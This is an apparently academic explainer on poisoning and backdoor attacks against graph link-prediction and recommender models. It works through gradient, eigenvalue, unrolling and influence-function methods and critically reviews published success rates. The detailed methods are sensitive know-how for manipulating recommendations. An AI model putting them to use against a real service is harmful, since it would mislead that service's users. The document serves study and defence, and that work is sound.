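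$R$ might be the score of the target pair in a targeted attack, or the model's total error in an untargeted one. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) combines the two kinds of goal for recommenders. Its targeted goal adds up the predicted ratings of chosen items, and its untargeted goal measures how much all the other predictions change. An attacker who maximizes the first minus the second promotes the chosen items while limiting changes to the other predictions.

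A small change in the graph affects $R$ in two ways:

$$\frac{dR}{d\hat G}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial R}{\partial \hat G}}_{\text{direct effect}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta^*}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\hat G}}_{\text{effect through training}}$$

Changed links can affect a graph neural network's predictions both directly and through training, but they affect ordinary matrix factorisation only through training. The effect through training is much harder to compute than the direct effect because it requires differentiating the outcome of a whole training run.

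Poisoning can also do much more damage by changing the trained weights than by changing the graph used for prediction. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, separated these effects in a graph neural network that classifies the nodes of Cora-ML, a citation network. They poisoned the graph heavily, with changes equal to 25% of its links. With weights trained on the clean graph, the model was 85% accurate on that graph and still 83% accurate on the poisoned one. With weights trained on the poisoned graph, it was only about 50% accurate, even on the clean graph, so nearly all of the damage came through training.

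### Why the problem is hard

In the six-person graph from the first section, an attacker who can't insert A–D directly has eight other unlinked pairs to choose from. That gives 28 ways to insert two links, few enough to try them all. The Cora citation network has 2,708 nodes and about 3.7 million pairs. If retraining took one second, testing each change on its own would take 42 days, and testing every combination of two would take more than 200,000 years. For recommenders, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, point out that finding the best fake profiles is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

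Machine learning usually avoids such searches by following a gradient, the list of derivatives that shows how a small change in each number would affect the result. But a link is either present or absent, so it can't be changed by a small amount. Most attacks therefore give links fractional weights during the calculation, then convert the weights to present or absent links afterwards.

The derivatives must still account for retraining. The equation for $\theta^*$ also assumes that training has a single outcome, but results vary with the random seed. Published attacks therefore approximate the effect of training, mainly with optimality conditions, eigenvalues, unrolled training or influence functions.

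### Differentiating the optimality conditions

When training has converged, no small change to the parameters lowers the training loss any further. Each parameter therefore satisfies an equation, its optimality condition, and Li, Wang and colleagues differentiate these equations instead of the training run. In their matrix factorisation model, user $i$ has an embedding $u_i$ and item $j$ has an embedding $v_j$. The literature calls these embeddings factors. If $M_{ij}$ is the rating that user $i$ gave item $j$, the condition for the item is

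$$\lambda v_j=\sum_i\left(M_{ij}-u_i^\top v_j\right)u_i$$

The sum covers every user who rated the item, real or fake. The constant $\lambda$ is the regulariser, which keeps the factors from growing too large. If the user factors stay fixed, the effect of a fake user's rating is

$$\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial M_{ij}}=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{i'}u_{i'}u_{i'}^\top\Big)^{-1}u_i$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $i'$ runs over everyone who rated the item. This is easiest to follow when each factor is a single number, because the condition then gives

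$$v=\frac{\sum_i u_iM_i}{\lambda+\sum_i u_i^2}$$

Suppose four real users, each with factor 1, rate an item 1, and $\lambda=1$. The item's factor is $4/(1+4)=0.8$, so the model predicts a rating of 0.8 for each of them. If a fake user with factor 2 then rates the item 5, the numerator rises to 14 and the denominator to 9, so the item's factor becomes $14/9$, or about 1.56. The prediction for every real user nearly doubles, although none of their ratings has changed. Each extra point on the fake rating would add $2/9$ to that prediction.

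The fake rating changes the item's factor because it differs from the model's prediction. Trained on the clean data, the model would have predicted $2\times0.8=1.6$ for this fake user. A rating of exactly 1.6 would have left the item's factor at 0.8.

This calculation holds all the user factors fixed. Li, Wang and colleagues set the derivative of the real users' factors to zero because the real ratings do not change, and Fang and colleagues do the same. But the optimality condition for a user's factor also contains the factors of the items that the user rated, and those do change. In the example, the model now predicts 1.56 for people who gave the item a 1. Further training would reduce this error by lowering these users' factors, which would undo part of the attack's gain, but the derivative of $2/9$ doesn't include this effect.

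The error would be more serious if the attacker relied on a single calculation. Li, Wang and colleagues use the derivative to change the fake ratings slightly, retrain the model and compute a new derivative. Retraining updates all the factors, so each round starts from a correct model, although the direction of each step may still be wrong.

Sun, Tang and colleagues apply the same method to links. Since DeepWalk and LINE implicitly factorise a matrix, the attacker can trace how a link's weight affects that matrix, then the embeddings, and finally the score of a pair. In LINE, the matrix entry for a link of weight $w$ is $\log w$ plus terms for the degrees, and its derivative is $1/w$, which is undefined for an absent link because its weight is 0. They therefore start absent links at a small weight such as 0.001, which makes the derivative 1,000, compared with 1 for an existing link. The gradient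 for a new link thus depends heavily on an arbitrary starting weight.

They also treat every node's degree as a constant, so the gradient omits how a new link changes the targets for a node's existing links. If a node with four links gains a fifth, LINE's target for each of the original four falls by $\log(5/4)$, or about 0.22.

### Estimating a change from eigenvalues

In *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) developed a way to estimate, without retraining DeepWalk, how adding or deleting a link affects it. They call each such change a flip.

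They start from the matrix that DeepWalk approximately factorises. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and its singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ measure how much each pattern contributes. With $K$ numbers per node, the best possible embeddings reproduce the $K$ largest patterns and lose the rest. The training loss at that optimum is therefore

$$L=\sqrt{\sum_{p>K}\sigma_p^2}$$

This formula removes the inner problem. The attacker no longer needs the random walks or the embeddings, only the singular values after each possible flip. Bojchevski and Günnemann obtain these from the solutions of $Au=\mu Du$, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix, $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the node degrees, $\mu$ is an eigenvalue and $u$ is its eigenvector, with one entry per node. If the attacker flips the link between nodes $i$ and $j$, eigenvalue $y$ changes by approximately

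$$\Delta\mu_y=\Delta w_{ij}\left(2u_{yi}u_{yj}-\mu_y\big(u_{yi}^2+u_{yj}^2\big)\right)$$

Here $\Delta w_{ij}$ is $1$ for an added link and $-1$ for a deleted one, and the eigenvectors are scaled so that $u^\top Du=1$. The first term comes from the change in the adjacency matrix, and the second comes from the change in the two nodes' degrees, which Sun, Tang and colleagues ignore.

In the six-person graph, one eigenvector has the entry $1/\sqrt{12}$ for A, B and C, and $-1/\sqrt{12}$ for D, E and F. Its eigenvalue is 1, the largest possible, because no link crosses between the groups. If the link A–E is added, the formula gives a change of $2\times(-1/12)-(1/12+1/12)=-1/3$, so the estimated eigenvalue is 0.67. A full recalculation gives 0.80. The estimate has the right direction but exaggerates the change, which isn't surprising when the new link is one of only seven. If the link A–B is deleted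 instead, the formula gives a change of 0, which is exactly right because the groups stay disconnected.

On Cora, the errors in 5,000 random flips were several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues, but the rest of the method uses cruder approximations. DeepWalk factorises the logarithm of the matrix. Bojchevski and Günnemann drop the logarithm because no tools exist for tracking the singular values of the matrix's logarithm. They then replace the singular values with an upper bound that depends on the eigenvalues and the smallest degree in the graph. For insertions, they consider only 20,000 randomly chosen unlinked pairs. Finally, they score each flip separately and take the best ones together, ignoring any influence one flip has on the value of another.

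One experiment tested most of this chain at once by comparing the estimated loss with the actual loss for 20,000 candidate flips on Cora. The correlation was 0.90 for the eigenvalue method and 0.11 for a gradient method. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it poorly predicts the effect of a change from 0 to 1. Testing single flips can't show whether their effects add up. But periodically recalculating the exact eigenvalues during the selection brought no benefit, so interactions between flips probably matter little for this goal.

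The goal of raising the training loss is a weaker point, because a high loss means that the embeddings reproduce the poisoned graph badly, which need not make them worse at a particular task. Among the simple baselines in the same experiments, choosing links by the degrees of their nodes raised the loss the most but did not harm node classification the most.

For a targeted attack, the attacker needs to know how the embeddings of the target pair change, which the overall loss does not show. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore use a second formula that estimates the change in each eigenvector. Its slowest step, a matrix inversion, does not depend on which link is flipped, so they compute it only once. They then estimate the average precision on the target pairs after each candidate flip and choose the flips that reduce it most. On their graphs, the eigenvector calculation takes a few minutes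 and the eigenvalue calculation takes a few seconds.

### Differentiating through the training run

A model without convenient optimality conditions still has a training procedure, and each step of that procedure has a derivative. In gradient descent with step size $\alpha$, the parameters change according to $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t,A)$. If $A$ has fractional weights, differentiating both sides gives

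$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA}=\left(I-\alpha\nabla_\theta^2L\right)\frac{d\theta_t}{dA}-\alpha\nabla_A\nabla_\theta L$$

The first term carries forward the graph's earlier effect on the parameters, and the second adds the graph's effect on the current step. Applying the rule at every training step, in order, gives the effect of each link on the trained model. Researchers call this procedure unrolling the training run, and they call the result a meta-gradient.

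The rating example shows how it relates to the optimality conditions. Let the fake rating be $r$, keep the user factors fixed, and train the item's factor with a step size of 0.05:

$$v_{t+1}=v_t-0.05\,(9v_t-4-2r)$$

At each step, the derivative of $v$ with respect to $r$ is 0.55 times its previous value plus 0.1. It is 0.1 after one step, 0.185 after three and 0.222 after ten, approaching the $2/9$ found earlier. Unrolling therefore gives the same derivative as the optimality conditions when training converges. It also works when training stops early, and it can allow every factor in the model to change.

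Computing the meta-gradient takes more memory because the attacker must store the parameters from every training step. Zügner and Günnemann unroll 100 training steps of a surrogate model, which the attacker trains in place of the victim model. They found that unrolling only 10 steps could make the attack considerably weaker. After computing the meta-gradient, they make only the permitted flip with the highest score, then retrain the surrogate from new random weights before choosing the next flip.

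The meta-gradient can also be approximated by treating the parameters at each training step as constants, computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the graph, and adding up these gradients over the whole run. This approximation has no strict derivation, but it avoids storing parameters and computing second derivatives. With changes to 5% of the links in Cora-ML, it raised the victim model's error rate from 16.6% to 21.8%, while the full meta-gradient with the same goal raised it to 22.0%. The gap was wider on a network of political blogs, where the error rate was 11.9% with the approximation and 16.3% with the full meta-gradient.

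Li, Zhuang and colleagues use a related method to attack the VGAE. They train a surrogate VGAE on the clean graph and, in each epoch (one round of training), compute an attack loss, which is high when the model gives the wrong answer for the target pair. After the last epoch, they take the gradient of the summed losses with respect to the adjacency matrix. The published algorithm doesn't specify whether this gradient also passes through the parameter updates. The method is true unrolling if it does, and closer to Zügner and Günnemann's less compute-intensive version if it doesn't.

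A second algorithm uses the gradient to choose which links to flip. It goes through the node pairs from the largest absolute gradient to the smallest until the budget runs out. It adds a link if the gradient is positive and the link is absent, and deletes one if the gradient is negative and the link is present. Otherwise it skips the pair, because an existing link can't be added and an absent one can't be deleted. For example, with gradients of $0.9$ for an existing link, $0.6$ for an absent one and $-0.5$ for another existing one, it would skip the first pair, link the second and unlink the third.

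The method therefore chooses all the flips from one gradient, computed on the clean graph. With a budget of 224 links, 5% of the links in their version of Cora, this takes one training run, whereas Zügner and Günnemann's procedure would take 224. However, the method does not account for how the first flips change the value of the later ones.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how the trained parameters would change if one training example had a little more or less weight. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took them from robust statistics in order to trace a model's prediction back to the examples responsible for it, and also used them to construct training-set attacks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the formula for extra weight $\epsilon$ on an example $z$:

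$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on that example, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The gradient measures how much the example's loss changes when the parameters change slightly, and the Hessian measures how quickly the total training loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. If the training loss is an average over $n$ examples, removing one corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$.

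The formula is exact for tiny changes in weight, but a fake rating is added at full weight. In the rating example, the clean item factor is 0.8, and the real ratings plus the regulariser hold it in place with a strength of $4+1=5$. The fake rating exerts a pull of $2\times(5-1.6)=6.8$, so the estimated change is $6.8/5=1.36$. The true change is only $6.8/9=0.76$, because the fake rating also raises the strength holding the factor in place from 5 to 9. For a fake user with a factor of 0.2 instead of 2, the estimate would be within 1% of the truth. Influence functions are therefore least accurate for the examples an attacker most wants to find.

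The estimates become even less accurate when several examples are combined. With two of the original fake users, adding the separate estimates gives 2.72, but the true change is 1.05. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) covers this problem and adds a second-order correction, which brought the estimates closer to the true values in linear models. Neural networks add another difficulty because the theory assumes a single, smooth minimum, though Koh and Liang report that the estimates can still be useful when this assumption fails.

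Fang and colleagues use influence functions to decide which real users the attack should focus on, and the optimality conditions to set the fake ratings. For each existing link between a user and an item, they estimate how removing it would change the promoted item's predicted ratings, and add up the absolute changes. A user's influence is the sum over that user's links. The attack then optimises its fake profiles for the 400 most influential users, which usually worked slightly better than optimising them for all users.

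Their paper describes the choice of these 400 users as NP-hard and proves that a greedy method achieves at least 63% of the best possible influence. But it defines a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences, so taking the 400 users with the highest scores is optimal. The main uncertainty is whether that sum matches the group's actual influence, and the 63% guarantee doesn't address this.

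*Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024) extends influence functions to recommenders that predict a user's next item from the order of past ones. It reports stronger attacks than its baselines, but leaves more efficient ways to estimate influence to future work.

### From fractional weights to whole links

An attack that uses fractional weights must eventually convert them into whole links or valid ratings. Sun, Tang and colleagues optimise the weights first, then insert the absent links whose weights are closest to 1. They note that converting every few steps would lose less in the conversion but might take more steps to converge, so they convert only once.

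In recommenders, converting the optimised values into valid ratings or clicks can discard much of the solution. One version of the attack by Li, Wang and colleagues picks each fake user's items at random beforehand and only caps the ratings at the permitted limits. Another optimises ratings for all items and then keeps only the largest. Fang and colleagues also keep the items with the highest optimised ratings, but they replace those ratings with random draws around each item's average, so the optimisation affects only which items are chosen. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) uses clicks instead of ratings. It converts every entry of at least 0.2 to 1, meaning a click, and all others to 0, so even entries as close as 0.19 and 0.2 get opposite values.

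Common neighbours show how much this can matter. Suppose an outsider controls two new accounts, X and Y, and may create two links to raise the score of the pair A–D. With fractional weights $w$, the score rises by

$$w_{XA}w_{XD}+w_{YA}w_{YD}$$

If all four weights are 0.5, the score rises by 0.5. The attacker must now keep two of the four links. Keeping X–A and X–D raises the score by 1, but keeping X–A and Y–A leaves it at 0. Because all four weights are equal, the attacker can't tell from the fractional solution which pair is better.

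Ranking links by their gradient on the clean graph also fails here, even though it needs no fractional solution. The derivative for X–A is the weight of X–D, which is 0. The other three links also have derivatives of 0, because each link has no effect without its partner. Choosing one flip at a time fails too, because the first flip has to look worthwhile on its own. Trained models are less likely to give gradients of exactly zero, but links can still be much more useful to the attacker together than separately.

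### The missing part of the gradient

Tang, Wen and Wang argue that earlier attacks on recommenders, including those by Li, Wang and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues, used only the direct effect of the fake data and ignored its effect through training. This seems to conflict with the rating example, where the item factor did respond to training.

The answer lies in what counts as direct. Li, Wang and colleagues train their model by alternating between two steps, solving for the item factors while the user factors stay fixed and then the reverse. After training, the predictions for item $j$ have an explicit formula, which in simplified form is

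$$\hat r_j=U\left(U^\top U+\lambda I\right)^{-1}U^\top m_j$$

where $U$ contains the factors of all users, real and fake, and $m_j$ contains their ratings of the item. The fake ratings appear in the formula itself, so it has a direct derivative. In the example, this derivative is again $2/9$. It includes the response of the item's factor, but $U$ also depends on the fake ratings, and the earlier attacks treat it as a constant. It would therefore be more accurate to describe their gradient as incomplete than as one that ignores training altogether.

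To measure the difference, Tang, Wen and Wang created artificial data with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items. They trained a matrix factorisation model with 100 ordinary gradient steps and unrolled either all of the steps or only the last ones. The promoted item reached the top ten for 36.8% of real users when they unrolled about 5% of the steps, and for 56.8% when they unrolled all 100. Both versions include some of the effect through training, so the gap measures how much weaker the attack is when unrolling stops early, and does not directly measure how much weaker it is when the user factors are held fixed.

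Tang, Wen and Wang's other results are less clear. They also built a neural recommender, ItemAE, that takes the fake data as an input, so the fake data affects its output directly as well as through training. On the artificial data, including the effect through training made the attack much stronger, but unrolling all 100 steps did not work best. They suspect that a slightly wrong gradient can help the search escape from poor solutions. On Gowalla, a dataset of visits to about 14,000 places, unrolling 10% of the steps did not improve the ItemAE attack in most cases. With matrix factorisation, the unrolled attack beat the version with fixed user factors on most victim models. But the two attacks trained their surrogate models with different algorithms, so the missing gradient term may not explain the whole difference.

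The evidence from graph neural networks is stronger. Zügner and Günnemann tested a gradient that treats the final trained weights as constants, which leaves only the direct effect of the changed links. Changing 5% of the links in Cora-ML with this gradient raised the victim model's error rate from 16.6% to only 17.2%. The full meta-gradient raised it to between 22.0% and 24.5%, depending on which loss the attacker tried to increase. A baseline that randomly added links between classes and deleted links within them reached 18.0%, but it used the true class of every node, which the other attacks did not have.

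## Making a model predict a link between two unrelated nodes

When an attacker uses the gradient methods from the last section to induce one false link, the resulting changes follow a pattern simple enough to reproduce by hand. As in the six-person graph, the attacker makes the neighborhoods of two unrelated nodes similar instead of adding a link between them.

### Shared neighbours

Cosine similarity measures how much two nodes' neighbour lists overlap. It is the number of shared neighbours divided by $\sqrt{d_id_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the nodes' degrees, and ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose $i$ and $j$ have four neighbours each and none in common, so their similarity is 0. If the attacker links $i$ to two of $j$'s neighbours, $i$ has six neighbours, $j$ has four, and they share two. The similarity rises to $2/\sqrt{24}=0.41$. If the attacker also links $j$ to two of $i$'s original neighbours,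 both nodes have six neighbours and share four, and the similarity rises to $4/6=0.67$.

Other ways of spending the same four links give quite different results:

| Four inserted links | Shared neighbours | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| $i$ to two of $j$'s neighbours, $j$ to two of $i$'s | 4 | 0.67 |
| $i$ to all four of $j$'s neighbours | 4 | 0.71 |
| Two new nodes, each linked to both $i$ and $j$ | 2 | 0.33 |
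| As in the first row, but $i$ and $j$ start with 40 neighbours each | 4 | 0.10 |

As before, an outside attacker who has to create new accounts achieves less with the same number of links, in this case half as much. It is much harder to make the model predict a link between well-connected nodes.

Graph autoencoders respond to the same overlap. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Link-Backdoor*, write out the encoder, which has two layers. Each layer adds up the features of a node's neighbours, scales them by the nodes' degrees and multiplies them by trained weights. If there were only one layer, no trained weights and a unique feature for every node, the dot product of two embeddings would be

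$$z_i\cdot z_j=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_id_j}}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{d_k}$$

where $k$ runs over the shared neighbours. This is the cosine similarity again, except that a shared neighbour counts for less the more links it has.

Training strengthens the effect. The model learns to reproduce the inserted link between $i$ and one of $j$'s neighbours, which moves $i$'s embedding towards the neighbour's embedding, already close to $j$'s. The training loss also includes the unlinked pair $i$–$j$ as an example of "no link", which pushes their embeddings apart, but this is only one of about 3.7 million pairs in a graph the size of Cora.

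### What an optimiser chooses

Sun and colleagues tested targeted attacks on DeepWalk and LINE, using the Facebook graph and two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer. In each setting they drew 32 target pairs at random, from unlinked test pairs when the attacker wanted to raise the score and from held-out real links when the attacker wanted to lower it. They reported the average change in the cosine similarity of the two nodes' embeddings, which does not show how many of the 32 pairs a service would newly have recommended.

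A direct attacker, who can add links only at the two target nodes, raised the scores much more than random additions did. The optimiser tended to link $i$ to $j$'s neighbours and $j$ to $i$'s, as in the example above, although it has no built-in rule about neighbours.

Sun and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which they describe as performing on "the same level" as their own attack. They used personalised PageRank to rank nodes by their importance to the target pair, then linked the top-ranked nodes to both targets. Personalised PageRank scores nodes by how often a random walk visits them if it keeps returning to its starting point, so it favours nodes close to that point. The simpler method uses no gradient and no knowledge of the embedding model, so for this goal, using the optimiser seems to add little beyond confirmation of which links matter.

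An indirect attacker can't change the links of either target node, but could still raise DeepWalk's scores by adding a few links, mostly between $i$'s neighbours and $j$'s neighbours. Such links leave the neighbour lists of $i$ and $j$ unchanged, so the cosine similarity of those lists stays at 0. DeepWalk's scores rise because its walks are longer than two steps. Suppose every neighbour in the example has four links, and the attacker links one neighbour of $i$ to one neighbour of $j$. The probability that a three-step walk from $i$ ends at $j$ rises from 0 to $\frac14\cdot\frac15\cdot\frac15=0.01$.

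The indirect route needs many more added links, though. Adding all 16 possible links between the two groups of neighbours raises the probability to about 0.06. A direct attacker who links $i$ to two of $j$'s neighbours gives a two-step walk from $i$ a 0.07 chance of ending at $j$.

### Success rates on graph autoencoders

Li and colleagues report that their attack, with budgets of 1% to 5% of the links, made the VGAE predict the chosen false link in 90% to 100% of attempts on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, a larger citation network. Random rewiring did so in 15% to 20% of attempts. The attack made the model reject a real link in 40% to 50% of attempts, compared with 10% to 15% for random rewiring.

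They also tested four earlier attacks. Zügner and Günnemann's meta-gradient attack and PGD (projected gradient descent) are both gradient attacks. IGA (iterative gradient attack) was designed for graph autoencoders. DICE follows a fixed rule, deleting links inside communities and adding links between them. The table gives the results on Cora with a 5% budget. The 95% confidence intervals in brackets are based on the binomial distribution with 20 attempts.

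| Attack | False link created | Real link removed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 100% (83–100) | 50% (27–73) |
| Meta-gradient | 70% (46–88) | 45% (23–68) |
| DICE | 65% (41–85) | 35% (15–59) |
| PGD | 60% (36–81) | 40% (19–64) |
| IGA | 60% (36–81) | 30% (12–54) |
| Random rewiring | 20% (6–44) | 10% (1–32) |

The new attack clearly beats random rewiring at creating false links. It probably also beats the meta-gradient attack, with 20 successes against 14, since two equally good methods would differ by that much only about 2% of the time. On Pubmed it leads the meta-gradient attack 18 to 13, a gap that would happen by chance about 13% of the time.

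These results can't rank the four earlier attacks, because with 20 attempts per method, two success rates near the middle of the range must differ by about 40 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The new attack's lead at removing links, which on Cora is a single pair, could also be due to chance. It leads or ties in all nine removal settings (three datasets with three budgets each), which is suggestive, but if Li and colleagues reused the same 20 pairs at every budget, the settings aren't independent tests.

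A budget of 1% is also large for an attack on a single pair. On Cora it allows about 45 changes, when the average node has between three and four links and the toy example needed only four changes. This probably explains why success hardly rises between 1% and 5%, and Li and colleagues suggest that a single pair needs few changes. Random rewiring is also a weak baseline, because 45 rewired links spread over 2,708 nodes will usually miss both target nodes. Random links at the target nodes, or the PageRank method, would have been a harder test.

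Another reason for caution about the 100% is that Li and colleagues' published algorithm, unlike that of Sun and colleagues, has no rule against changing the target pair, so it could insert the target link directly. The model would then only be reproducing a link from its training data. Li and colleagues don't report which links the attack chose, so it's impossible to say how often this happened.

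### Models that examine the area around a pair

SEAL, a link predictor based on a graph neural network, classifies each pair of nodes separately. It extracts the subgraph of all nodes within one or two steps of either node, labels each node by its position relative to the pair, and classifies the subgraph as "link" or "no link". *Adversarial Attacks on Link Prediction Algorithms Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Ji and Li, 2020) describes an evasion attack on SEAL, made after the model was trained on clean data. The attack is still relevant to poisoning because it shows which links around a pair the trained model relies on.

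The attacker knows the graph and the model completely but may not add or delete the target link. The number of changes can't exceed the sum of the two nodes' degrees, and the changes must leave the graph's degree distribution almost the same. A greedy search tries every permitted change near the pair, makes the one that helps the attack most, and repeats.

A faster version considers only changes that add or remove common neighbours, which Lin and colleagues define loosely as nodes close to both targets. When it brings in a node from further away, it adds that node's links to both sides at the same time. This avoids the problem described in the last section, where each of two links looks useless without the other.

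| Network | Average degree | Greedy search | Common neighbours only | Greedy search, 25% of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network scientists (co-authors) | 3.5 | 100% | 79% | 97.5% |
| US airlines | 12.8 | 96.3% | 98% | 66.3% |
| Worm neurons | 14.5 | 87.5% | 82% | 72.5% |
| Political blogs | 27.4 | 82.5% | 78% | 69.9% |

The numbers are average success rates over five runs. In the last column, the attacker can manipulate only a random quarter of the nodes. The restricted search does nearly as well as the full one on three of the four networks, so SEAL evidently learned a rule that depends heavily on common neighbours, although it could have learned any rule from its subgraphs. In one example from the co-author network, inserting a single link changed the prediction from "no link" to "link".

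The attack's success rate falls as a network's average degree rises, and the same pattern appears among pairs within the airline network. When the attacker controlled a quarter of the nodes, the attack succeeded on 91% of pairs whose degrees summed to less than 30, 65% of those from 30 to 89, and 44% of those with 90 or more. The rate fell even though the attacker's budget grows with the degrees, which allowed more changes around the higher-degree pairs.

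Lin and colleagues did not retrain SEAL on the changed graph, and the effect of retraining remains untested. Retraining probably wouldn't undo the attack, because changing a few links around one pair alters only a few of the thousands of subgraphs that SEAL learns from.

### Creating a link and removing one

In the first version of their paper, from April 2025, Li and colleagues mistakenly write that removing real links has the "significantly higher" success rate. Creating false links has the higher rate in both of the paper's tables, in the next sentence and in the conclusion. On Cora, the gap between 20 false links created and 10 real links removed is too large to be due to chance, and all five attacks show a difference in the same direction in every setting.

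Li and colleagues explain the gap by analogy, saying that introducing two people is easier than ending a friendship. The analogy doesn't carry over to the model, which only compares a score with a threshold, and the threshold has a large effect on which task is easier. The table compares the pair from the first example, with four neighbours each and none shared, with a truly related pair that share all four of their neighbours. It gives the fewest changes needed to move each pair across a threshold, using only insertions for the first pair and only deletions for the second.

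| Similarity threshold | Insertions to create a false link | Deletions to remove a real one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 2 |

Whether it is easier to create a link or remove one depends on the model's threshold for predicting a link. When the threshold is low, a little evidence of a relation is enough to create a link, but an attacker who wants to remove one has to destroy nearly all of the evidence.

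Li and colleagues don't state their threshold. If it was 0.5, the usual choice for a link probability, it was a low one because of how they trained the model. Links are so rare in Cora that a model could do well in training by rejecting every pair. To prevent this, the training loss multiplies the error on each real link by a weight

$$w=\frac{N^2-\sum_{ij}A_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}A_{ij}}$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes. With 2,708 nodes and 4,488 links, $w$ is about 816. Now take a group of pairs that the model can't tell apart, a share $p$ of which have links. The score $s$ that minimises the loss for this group is

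$$s=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

This equals 0.5 when $p=1/(1+w)$, which is about 0.12%, the share of all pairs in the graph that have a link. A score of 0.5 therefore means that a pair looks about as likely to be linked as an average pair, not that it has a 50% chance of being linked. Pairs from a group in which only 1% are linked would score 0.89. Real training won't match the formula exactly, because a VGAE also has to keep its embeddings close to a fixed distribution. Still, an attack that creates a false link has to make two unrelated papers look only slightly more related than average, while one that removes a real link has to make two related papers look less related than two papers picked at random.

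Node features probably widen the gap. Each paper in Cora comes with a list of the words it contains, and papers that cite each other tend to share vocabulary. Inserting links can mix an unrelated paper's words into a node's embedding, but deleting links can't remove the node's own words, and this attacker isn't allowed to edit features.

The ends of a real link also tend to be joined by several routes, all of which support the prediction, so a predicted link is easier to remove where there are few. Sun and colleagues built a network of 1,000 researchers, half in machine learning and data mining and half in computer security, in which only 3.6% of the links crossed between the fields. Deleting five links, none of them attached to either researcher, cut DeepWalk's score for a link between a security researcher and a machine learning researcher from 0.67 to 0.37. The two links that the optimiser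 ranked highest lay on the shortest path between the two researchers.

An attacker can also lower a score by adding links, so that shared neighbours make up a smaller proportion of a node's neighbours. If two nodes share all four of their neighbours and one of them gains twelve unrelated ones, their similarity falls from 1 to 0.5. Sun and colleagues found that on Cora even random additions could lower DeepWalk's score for a real link by about 0.8, which left little room for their optimised attack to do better. DeepWalk uses no node features, and added links easily outnumber the existing ones on a node with only three or four.

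Lin and colleagues' results also count against a general rule that removing links is hard. Half of their target pairs were real links and half were unlinked, and they report only the combined success rate. Even if every failure of the greedy search was a failed removal, it removed at least 65% of the real links on the political blogs and 93% on the airline network. These rates are well above the 40% to 50% on the VGAE, though SEAL's attacker also knew the trained model. The difficulty seems specific to the VGAE's combination of model, features and (probably) threshold. A study could measure the threshold's contribution by reporting the success rates for adding and removing links at several thresholds, along with the share of all unlinked pairs that the clean model already accepts at each.

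### Invented nodes and backdoors

An attacker can also induce a false link between nodes that share no neighbours. In *LiSA* (2025), the attacker adds a group of invented nodes that has no links to the original graph, and is not allowed to change anything else. The attacker designs the group so that a link recommender suggests connections between it and the target nodes. Since the two start out unconnected, the recommender presumably responds to the invented nodes' features. The suggested connections then become part of the graph, where they mislead a second model that classifies the target nodes, as links inserted by the attacker do in other attacks.

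A backdoor attack lets the attacker choose the target pair after training, whereas in the attacks described so far the attacker picks a pair first and then changes the graph around it. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model learns to associate a hidden pattern, the trigger, with a link. The model behaves almost normally except when the trigger appears around an unlinked pair, where it predicts a link. *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks* (2024) uses a single extra node as the trigger, while Zheng and colleagues use a small group of invented nodes. In both cases, the attacker has to change the graph before training and again at prediction time.

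Zheng and colleagues' optimised triggers succeeded on 51% to 100% of target pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. Randomly built triggers with the same number of links succeeded on 30% to 77%. One reason may be that any trigger attached to both nodes of a pair gives them common neighbours, which would raise the pair's score even in a model with no backdoor.

The scores also support the suspicion about thresholds. The cut-off was apparently 0.5, since no reported average score for the successful false links is below it. For four of the five models, those averages were between 0.54 and 0.72, and all but one of the 20 were below 0.65. A slightly higher threshold might have made many of these attacks fail. The fifth model, GIC, which groups nodes into clusters, gave some false links scores close to 1. Testing a cleanly trained model on the same pairs with the same triggers would distinguish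 the two explanations, because the backdoor can't be the cause of any false link that this model also predicts.

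## Lowering accuracy across a whole graph

An untargeted attack aims to lower a model's accuracy over a whole set of test pairs. Sun and colleagues measure the damage by average precision, which depends only on the order of the scores and so has no useful gradient. Their attack minimises a simpler quantity instead:

$$L=\sum_{(i,j)\in T_{\text{pos}}}s_{ij}-\sum_{(i,j)\in T_{\text{neg}}}s_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of two nodes' embeddings, $T_{\text{pos}}$ contains the held-out real links, and $T_{\text{neg}}$ contains an equal number of unlinked pairs. $L$ falls when real links score lower or unlinked pairs score higher, so the most effective changes shift many test pairs at once.

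### What 300 links can do

The table shows average precision on two citation networks after 300 changes. The high-degree baseline adds or deletes links between the nodes with the most links.

| Graph and action | Model | Clean | Random | High-degree | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, add | DeepWalk | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.904 | 0.503 |
| Cora, add | LINE | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.888 | 0.766 |
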